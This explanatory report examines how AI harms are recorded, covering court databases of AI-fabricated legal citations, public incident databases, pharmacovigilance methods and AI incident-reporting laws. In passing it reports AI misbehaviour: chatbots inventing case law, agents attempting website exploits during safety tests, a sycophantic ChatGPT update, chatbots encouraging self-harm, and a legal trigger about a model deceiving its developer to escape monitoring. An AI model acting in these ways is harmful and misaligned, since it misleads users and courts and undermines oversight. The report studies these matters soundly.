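Charlotin's database lists court decisions in cases where a party relied on content that AI had made up. Its entries come from courts, whereas public incident databases rely heavily on the news media. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reported 129 cases in 12 countries, soon after Charlotin had added more than 30 in May. The total had reached 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reported more than 1,300 in April 2026. The legal technology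 company Vaquill found 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

These totals imply that the database grew by roughly five cases a day from December to April, and at about the same rate from April to October. The number of cases is still rising quickly, but the sharp acceleration of 2025 seems to have ended. This could mean that lawyers' behaviour has stopped getting worse, or that Charlotin cannot find and record cases any faster.

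The earlier growth is ambiguous too. More lawyers were using AI, but judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for invented cases. A fake citation that went unnoticed in 2023 might have led to a sanction in 2025.

A separate analysis published by Law360 Canada shows a similar rise, with seven Canadian decisions flagging fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The courts found or presumed that AI was involved in 82 of these 111 decisions. False citations can also have other origins, such as a person's mistake, so a database of this kind may wrongly attribute some of them to AI.

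### Errors that courts miss

In a note quoted by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says the database excludes the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations and AI use in court filings. A fake citation won't appear in the database if neither side looks up the case, the parties settle first, or a lawyer quietly withdraws the brief. A judge may also ignore an invented case without mentioning it in the ruling.

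Courts are probably best at catching decisions that don't exist, because a quick search exposes them. It takes longer to notice that a real decision doesn't support a lawyer's point, because somebody has to read it, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what it means. Charlotin records "fabricated" and "misrepresented" material separately. The entry for *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland case from January 2026, lists two fabricated items and four misrepresented ones.

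Omissions are even harder to detect, because a brief contains no false statement when a chatbot fails to mention a decision that would have won the case. Much legal advice also never reaches a court. A tenant who moves out because a chatbot misstated the law may never learn that the advice was wrong.

Developers can address the errors that courts catch without waiting for more sanctions. Once the first cases showed that chatbots invent court decisions, anyone could test for this by asking legal questions and looking up the citations. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues tested leading AI legal research tools, which search real legal documents before answering, and found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Such a test measures how often a tool makes errors, which court records can't do because nobody knows how many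 AI answers lawyers used without trouble.

### The conditions that made the evidence usable

Invented citations produce unusually good outcome evidence because briefs are public, opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find mistakes in them, and the answer usually comes within months. The standard for error is also clear, because a cited decision either exists or doesn't. Errors that courts miss usually lack at least one of these advantages. For example, a tenant's conversation with an AI is private, and there is no equally simple test for whether a brief misrepresents a real decision.

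Influence campaigns meet the conditions less fully. Their posts are public, and companies, governments and journalists all have reasons to investigate them. But the lag before a report can be long. The earliest of the Iranian articles appeared 15 months before OpenAI reported them. The Breakout Scale provides a clear standard for how far a message spread, but not for how much damage it did, so OpenAI can only guess at the effect of an output even when it knows exactly which one appeared in public, as it often does. Court cases have a different gap, because the court often doesn't know which model produced a false citation, although it usually knows exactly what was wrong with it.

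Academic papers could provide similar evidence, because they are public and their references are easy to look up. But a referee gains little from checking every reference, while a lawyer who finds an invented case can embarrass an opponent and perhaps win. Medical advice is much further from meeting the conditions, as the bromide case shows.

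## Public incident databases: which harms get recorded

Charlotin's database covers one kind of error in one setting. Other public databases try to record every kind of harm from AI, and they rely mainly on news reports. They can reveal kinds of harm that a company's policy leaves out, but not how common a harm is, and they seldom help anyone check an individual harm label.

### How the databases gather reports

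The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on aviation accident records. Anyone can submit an article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. They accept near misses as well as actual harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that the AIID held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. By mid-November, incident numbers on the AIID website had reached 1828, though the highest number is not an exact count.

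The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, compiled mostly by software. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process.

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
3. Language models sort them into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides.
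4. A model writes a summary and records details such as the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,000 incidents and hazards in late September 2026. In the spring, hazards made up 37% of the total. The hazard category is broad, and recent entries include a forecast that 11 million American workers may have to change occupation by 2035 and a bank's warning that a shopping agent from Meta could hurt Apple's revenue.

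The AIAAIC Repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. It began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. An undated description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* puts its size at more than 1,000 entries. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify reports in the AIID and collects none of its own.

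### Events instead of outputs

Harm labels apply to outputs or conversations, while a database entry describes an event, which may involve one output or millions. The AIID's newest entries in November 2026 included a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone and a Taiwanese gang that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, each counted as one incident.

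Editors often struggle to decide where an event begins and ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. When the harm ended is also unclear, since some children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database charts the time from each incident to its first published report, but that lag means little when the harm has no clear date.

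Chatbots make the problem worse because one model can give thousands of people the same bad answer. Paeth and colleagues suggest recording such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident. That would keep the list of incidents manageable, though someone would still have to report each variant.

Automated merging can also leave one event counted several times. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

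Many entries also lack the output, or even the name of the model. Incident 1828 in the AIID describes AI agents attempting exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, during another company's safety tests. Epoch did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved, so a developer who reads the entry cannot tell whether its own model needs correcting.

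Sometimes a news report quotes a harmful reply, and a reviewer can compare it with the label. The evidence then comes from the article or the lawsuit behind it, and the database only helps the reviewer find it. Selective labels make false alarms even harder to find this way.

### Six stages from a harm to a record

Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from a harm to a database entry into six stages. The table shows these stages for two of their examples, with some details added for illustration.

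| Stage | What has to happen | A self-driving car kills someone | A credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The death is obvious | Applicants see only a refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's role | The car has no driver | The bank may not mention a model |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | Police and a regulator investigate | The bank replaces the model and keeps no analysis |
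| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Reporters cover the investigation | No applicant can afford to sue |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Many outlets carry the story in English | A local paper covers it in another language |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It plainly does | An editor may see no distinct event |

A harm has to pass every stage, so the chance that it enters the database is

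P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where each p is the chance of passing a stage after passing the ones before it. Mengesha and colleagues give no values for these chances. Suppose that one kind of harm has an 80% chance at each stage and another has a 30% chance. The database will record 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the first kind and 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, of the second. The chances at each stage differ by a factor of less than three, but the first kind is 360 times as likely to enter the record.

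Differences in recording rates can make the rarer of two harms look more common. Suppose one kind of harm happens 1,000 times and another 100,000 times, and a database contains about 262 cases of the first and 73 of the second. A reader would conclude that the first was more common, although the second happened 100 times as often.

A single weak stage can keep most harms out of the database. If each harm has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages and a 1% chance of passing the sixth, only about 0.3% of them are recorded. Attribution is probably a weak stage for harms from chatbots' medical advice, as the bromide case suggests.

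### Who appears in the record, and who explains it

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. Members of the public suffered harm in 39% of the incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, and these groups overlap. The percentages describe the database and can't be applied to AI harm in general. Almost all the reports come from English-language media, and a few people's interests can affect the totals. Seven incidents concern police use of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, and Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on policing partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

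The number of articles per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, does not reliably measure public attention either. One prolific contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

The companies responsible for AI systems are the most likely to have the logs, but they rarely supply the information missing from incident reports. Since 2023 the AIID has tagged official responses from the organisations responsible for the systems. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, attached to 48 incidents, but 97% of them did not meet the database's own definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a comment that a journalist had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and these explained little about what the company had learned or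 would change.

Without such details, the cause of an incident often stays uncertain. Paeth and colleagues think people should record incidents anyway, since aviation and cybersecurity face similar uncertainty. One classification scheme used with the AIID marks each technical cause as known or potential. This is good practice because a developer can then ignore the guesses when deciding whether a label was wrong.

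Severity ratings also depend on judgment. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents, rating the severity of ten types of harm in each. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Their agreement on the EU AI Act's risk categories was 0.56. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer, which MIT used to test eight language models.

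Several models matched the final severity ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, though agreement among the reviewers was low. On the AI Act's categories, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's classification schemes. However, MIT had written the clarifications after studying mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others. MIT plans a larger study, and the tracker's website describes trends in its data as only indicative.

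The low agreement between the reviewers is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct harm labels with incident reports, because someone has to label the outcomes too. The reviewers knew an event had happened and had read the reports about it, but still disagreed about how bad it was.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to compare incidents with safety testing. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or credibly might have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

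Jiao and colleagues gave each incident a code for the harm to an individual child and another for any wider harm to society. A third code recorded the "failure mode", the most direct reason the system was involved in the harm. After a pilot, two members of the team coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. On a random sample of 150, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so the team treats its findings about failure modes as provisional.

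| Failure | Incidents | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance or product design | 779 | Use that violates the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure | 196 | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Leaks of private information |

The most common harms to individual children were to their dignity or identity (475 incidents) and to their psychological health (409). Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Invented facts, which many safety tests look for, were the main failure in only 47.

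Jiao and colleagues argue that tests of a model's replies cannot anticipate many of these harms, and three of their cases show why. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard based on the user's age or distress could have protected them. In the Character.AI case involving Megan Garcia's son, the harm may have built up over months of conversation without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. In an accuracy test, this would count as one false positive, but it became serious because nobody checked the alert before the police responded.

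The right label for a chatbot's reply can depend on who is reading it. In 2023, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A rater who assumed the user was an adult might have approved the same replies.

These cases are good evidence that a safety test needs to cover more than single replies to an anonymous adult. But the study's title goes further than its evidence. Jiao and colleagues ran no benchmarks, so they don't show that the systems in their incidents had passed any. The table also doesn't show that the 196 technical failures are the only incidents better model tests could have prevented. Jiao and colleagues count the My AI case as a violation of norms, but a journalist discovered the problem by testing the chatbot, and its developer could have done the same. Some cases of malicious use involve image generators that produced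 sexual images of children, which a content test should detect.

The claim that harm to one child is often linked to wider harm is also weaker than it looks. The coders gave 1,329 of the 1,331 incidents a code for wider harm, which almost guaranteed a link. Many of the incidents involved systems other than chatbots, such as robotaxis and video recommendations, for which a label on a piece of text would be irrelevant.

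### Slow harms and children's own accounts

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that news reports miss some harms. A child who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, or whose views it subtly shifts, may never experience a single event that a reporter could write about. Their list of possible harms includes desensitisation, but none of the 1,331 incidents received that code. This may be partly because coders could give each child's harm only one code and had to choose the most prominent harm. A company that set its priorities by these counts would rank desensitisation last, without evidence that it is rare.

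No child's own account appears in the data. Every incident reached the researchers through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a company, and adults may notice different things than children do. For example, a parent might notice that a teenager spends five hours a day with a companion app, while the teenager is more upset by something the app said. Researchers would learn more about such harms by interviewing children than by collecting more news reports.

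The sources are also mostly in English, and the researchers did not record countries, so nobody can tell from the data how the pattern varies around the world.

Despite these gaps, the study shows that incident databases are good at revealing missing categories of harm. The Almendralejo case alone shows that an image tool can harm someone who has never used it, and a developer can immediately write a test for that. Similarly, the AIID has an entry on a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Most raters would find such advice harmless if they did not know who had asked for it.

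The counts are much less useful. The 316 incidents of sexualisation and 79 of compulsive use do not show that sexualisation is four times as common. A fake nude circulating around a school gives parents, police and reporters something definite to act on, while compulsive use can look like ordinary teenage phone use. If sexualisation incidents had a fairly small advantage at each of the six stages, that could produce the whole difference.

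### What rising counts mean

The number of recorded incidents is growing quickly. Reports to the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for 2025 had passed that of 2024 by October, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. Atherton (2026) counts 108 new AIID incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 from May to July in a later roundup.

People disagree about whether this means more harm, more use of AI or more attention from the press. All three affect the count, which is roughly

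N = E × h × q,

where E is the amount of use, h is the harm per use and q is the chance that a harm enters the database. A 50% rise could mean that use grew by half and nothing else changed. It could also mean that use tripled while harm per use halved. Or AI may have caused no more harm than before, and reporters became 50% more likely to write about it. For the AIID, q also depends on how much time a small number of contributors have.

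The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the volume of all AI news. It says on its website that this share has fallen, but in a January 2026 conference talk it described the share as stable (OECD, 2026). Either result is a reason not to treat the raw totals as a measure of danger. But the share does not account for how much AI is used, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to safety. If newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI investment, the share will fall even if just as many people are hurt. The overall figure also combines different trends. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are taking a growing share of coverage while others are declining.

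Mengesha and colleagues instead try to estimate use directly. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and the number involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the distance driven grew from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about nine to about five. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but the crash rate would still have fallen unless that estimate was far too high.

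Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm is much less certain. They calculate that US conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, the share of conversations with such a response fell from 60% to 33%. Their model assigned a weight of only 59% to this pattern of more use and less harm per use, and 32% to the data being too uncertain to classify.

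This estimate is also difficult to use as a check on harm labels, because the estimated improvement itself depends on such labels. "Harm" here means an undesired reply, and the researchers took the proportions from OpenAI's October 2025 tests on hard conversations and applied them to every chatbot.

Incident databases contributed almost nothing to the calculation. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues used such counts only as a minimum. They recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms this private.

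## Drug side-effect reports and the new duties to report AI incidents

Drug regulators have learned a lot from the reports of harm they have collected since the 1960s, even though the reports are incomplete and biased. The reports help regulators notice that a drug may be dangerous, and other studies then measure how dangerous it is. The same approach could work for chatbots, but it needs better data than news articles. The laws that now require AI companies to report incidents will provide little of that data, because most of these laws don't cover ordinary harmful answers.

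### Reports that miss most reactions

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The World Health Organization responded with an international programme to monitor drug reactions. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to introduce spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients report problems they suspect a drug caused, without having to prove the connection.

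Most drug reactions never reach the regulator. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies looked for drug reactions in hospitals and general practices and checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

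Even severe drug reactions may go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of a patient's skin die and peel off. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, but its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes much better reporting at an Australian centre, with reports for 71.6% of 81 patients who had severe skin reactions. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, still describes under-reporting as a recurring problem.

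These figures probably understate the gap, because they count only reactions that somebody recognised. If nobody connects a stroke with the drug that caused it, the stroke is missing from both the research and the official reports.

Researchers can estimate under-reporting of drug reactions by actively looking for reactions. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. No comparable estimate seems to exist for chatbots.

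### The reporting odds ratio

Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) doesn't require that number, because it compares reports with other reports. An analyst sorts every report in a database into a two-by-two table, as in this invented example.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 |
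| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 198,000 |

The ratio is

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = (40 × 198,000) / (960 × 2,000) ≈ 4.1.

Liver injury makes up 4% of the reports about drug X but only 1% of the reports about other drugs. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the analyst calculates a 95% confidence interval:

exp( ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ).

Here the interval runs from 3.0 to 5.7. *Characteristic analysis of adverse reactions of finerenone* uses a common set of thresholds of at least three reports, a ratio above 2 and a lower limit above 1. Drug X meets all three, so it has a signal for liver injury, which means somebody should investigate.

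The number of users cancels out. If twice as many people had taken drug X, there would be about 80 reports of liver injury and 1,920 of other reactions, and the ratio would still be 4.1. Some kinds of under-reporting cancel out too. Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of reactions in the four cells, and let q be the share of each that people report. Then

ROR = (AD / BC) × (q_a × q_d) / (q_b × q_c).

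If doctors report 6% of the cases of every reaction to every drug, the second fraction equals 1. It also equals 1 if they report every reaction to drug X twice as often as they do for other drugs because X is new, or if they report liver injury twice as often as other reactions for every drug.

Extra reporting of one reaction to one drug doesn't cancel out, and this is the kind of reporting that publicity causes. If a newspaper links drug X to liver injury and doctors start reporting that combination three times as often, the 40 reports become 120 and the ratio rises to 12.4, even though no more patients are hurt. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines* calls the increased reporting of serious or widely publicised events "notoriety bias". Publicity can also hide a signal. The extra liver injury reports increase the total for drug X, so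 a rash that the drug really causes becomes a smaller share of its reports.

The ratio cannot show what share of the drug's users had a liver injury. The 40 reports could come from 10,000 users or from 10 million, and *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that the reports contain no information on people who took the drug and stayed well. Sales figures would help, but the analyst would still have to guess how many reactions went unreported. The 40 reports would represent about 220 cases of liver injury if 82% of cases went unreported, and 2,000 if 98% did.

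A high ratio doesn't prove that a drug is riskier than its competitors. A drug with few other side effects has few other reports, so one reaction can make up a large share of the total. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes comparisons between these ratios and the relative risks found in proper studies. The correlations were only moderate to weak, even for the kinds of reaction where a match was most likely.

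### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

A few reports can lead to a reliable answer, as they did for RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which is a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By early July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it.

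Fifteen was not obviously too many. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in 100,000 infants went to hospital with intussusception each year anyway. In the week after vaccination, the expected number of cases by chance was therefore

1,500,000 × (51 / 100,000) / 52 ≈ 15.

Twelve of the reported infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But officials knew that such reporting is incomplete, so the actual number of cases could be far higher. Most of the reported cases had followed the first of three doses, which would be odd if the vaccine had nothing to do with them. Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. In July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and in October the manufacturer withdrew it.

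In the main controlled study, published in 2001, Murphy and colleagues compared the vaccination records of 429 infants who had developed intussusception with those of 1,763 similar infants who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high three to 14 days after the first dose as without the vaccine. The researchers estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

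The reports alone could not have produced that estimate. Murphy and colleagues started with hospital cases, whether or not anyone had blamed the vaccine, and compared them with healthy infants, using dated vaccination records. A similar study of chatbots would need dated records of what each patient had read, which doctors usually lack, as in the bromide case.

### What the method would need for AI

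A reporting system for AI would need to identify the model version. Reports that named only "ChatGPT" would not distinguish the sycophantic update of April 2025 from the versions before and after it. Users often don't know the version, so the chatbot could attach a short code to each conversation for them to copy into a report.

Reporters would also need standard terms for what happened, like those drug regulators have in MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary. Without shared terms, three people might describe similar events as a delusion, a manic episode and a breakdown, and an analyst could miss the pattern. The choice of terms can also introduce bias. *Agent-Specific Clinical Profiles of Antibiotic-Associated Encephalopathy* repeated its analysis without the term "toxic encephalopathy" in case doctors preferred it when they already suspected a drug. "AI psychosis" has the same flaw because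 it presupposes that AI was the cause.

All the reports should go into one database. Dixon and Frase (2024) found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC used different classifications, which makes their entries hard to compare. If every AI company kept its own reports, OpenAI could compare one version of ChatGPT with another, but it could not tell whether a problem was worse in ChatGPT than in Claude or Gemini.

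The other systems in the table also have to be comparable. For example, 60% of the reports about a companion app might concern psychological harm, compared with 3% of the reports about a coding assistant. The ROR would be almost 50, but it would mostly show that people talk to the app about their feelings and use the assistant to write software. Comparing the app with other companion apps would be much fairer, though people in distress may still prefer some apps to others.

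Publicity would be a serious problem even with good data, since news of one lawsuit prompts other families to look for a chatbot's role in their own cases. Drug researchers can check whether a signal was already there before the first news coverage. An analyst could try the same check for chatbots, but the first news story often comes before there are enough incident reports to analyse.

### Medical devices that contain AI

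The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already collects reports of harm from some AI products, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, because it regulates them as medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined roughly 950 reports filed between 2010 and 2023, which they matched against 823 devices. The average was little more than one report per device. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports, but the others are very unlikely to have been nearly free of problems.

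Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system is inadequate for AI. Its forms suit devices that break, but an AI model can keep running normally while its answers get worse, for instance because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. A tumour missed for this reason looks like any other missed tumour, so nobody sees a malfunction to report.

An earlier study, *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023), examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in how people used the device caused only 7%, but were about four times as likely to harm a patient. Counting only the AI's own errors would have missed most of these events, and a similar count for chatbots may miss cases where a correct answer harms someone who misunderstands it.

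Requiring companies to report harms does not ensure that anyone detects them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central system, because the law requires them to. The law produces many reports that would not otherwise exist, but a manufacturer can report only what a hospital or patient has noticed and passed on.

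### What AI laws require in December 2026

The main European rule is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission issued draft guidance on reporting them in September 2025.

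Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus has since delayed much of the high-risk regime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the text of that law, gives late technical standards as one reason. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products.

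The delay does not explicitly cover Article 73, because it is in another chapter. But the delay does postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report incidents probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

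The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act will do the same, under reporting rules set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The governor signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026, after changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

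| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish reports | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
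| EU code of practice | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days, or 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for infrastructure disruption | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | August 2025 for the underlying legal duty |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Reports exempt from public records law, with an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | January 2026 |
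| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Reports exempt from public records law, with an anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | January 2027 |

The AI Office receives the Article 73 reports when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). OpenAI, for example, would send its reports to the AI Office if it sold a high-risk system based on one of its own models.

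### Whether an ordinary harmful answer would count

In California and New York, it almost certainly would not. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same four triggers as SB 53:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
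- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

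Neither Bowen Wan's death after she stopped her epilepsy drug nor the eight killings at Tumbler Ridge would meet this definition. Even if the same bad medical advice killed 1,000 people in separate homes, a developer could argue that these were 1,000 incidents, none of them reportable. The narrow scope makes sense for laws about catastrophes, but it means that no one could tell from a year without reports in California whether ordinary chatbot advice had caused harm.

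Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California, through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a mother's report about a chatbot's advice to her son would probably fall outside the definition of such an incident. The state must also review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public.

Article 73 would rarely apply to a general-purpose chatbot either. For example, it would generally not cover a chatbot's answer to a man who asks what to use in place of table salt. It could cover software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

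The European code comes closest. It covers deaths and serious harm to physical or mental health, even if the model contributed only indirectly and only one person was harmed. If a death like Wan's happened in Europe, the developer might well have to report it, but only if it learned of the death and considered it reasonably likely that its model had contributed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, so it might decide that it didn't have to report a similar case.

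The code at least calls on companies to look for incidents. It suggests checking police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and making it easier for users and others to report incidents. This could bring some cases to a regulator before anyone sues, though a company that relies mainly on the media will find the same kinds of cases that the public databases contain.

In China, by contrast, AI companies must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about "illegal content", according to Wei and Heim. That can include an ordinary answer, but the duty to tell the government depends on what the text contains, so such a report is closer to a harm label than to outcome evidence.

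None of these systems would allow an analyst to calculate a useful reporting odds ratio (ROR), because the method needs many reports of ordinary problems with many products and the laws require only a few reports of extreme problems. The public will also see very little detail. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the law requires it to be anonymised and aggregated. Developers will not be able to use the summary to correct their labels unless it names the models involved.

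### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

To see how a better system for reporting AI incidents might work, Wei and Heim studied nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They argue that a system's designers should first decide whether they want to learn from incidents or hold companies responsible. One system rarely does both well, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes.

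The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots and other aviation workers report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The government involved the industry in designing the system from the start.

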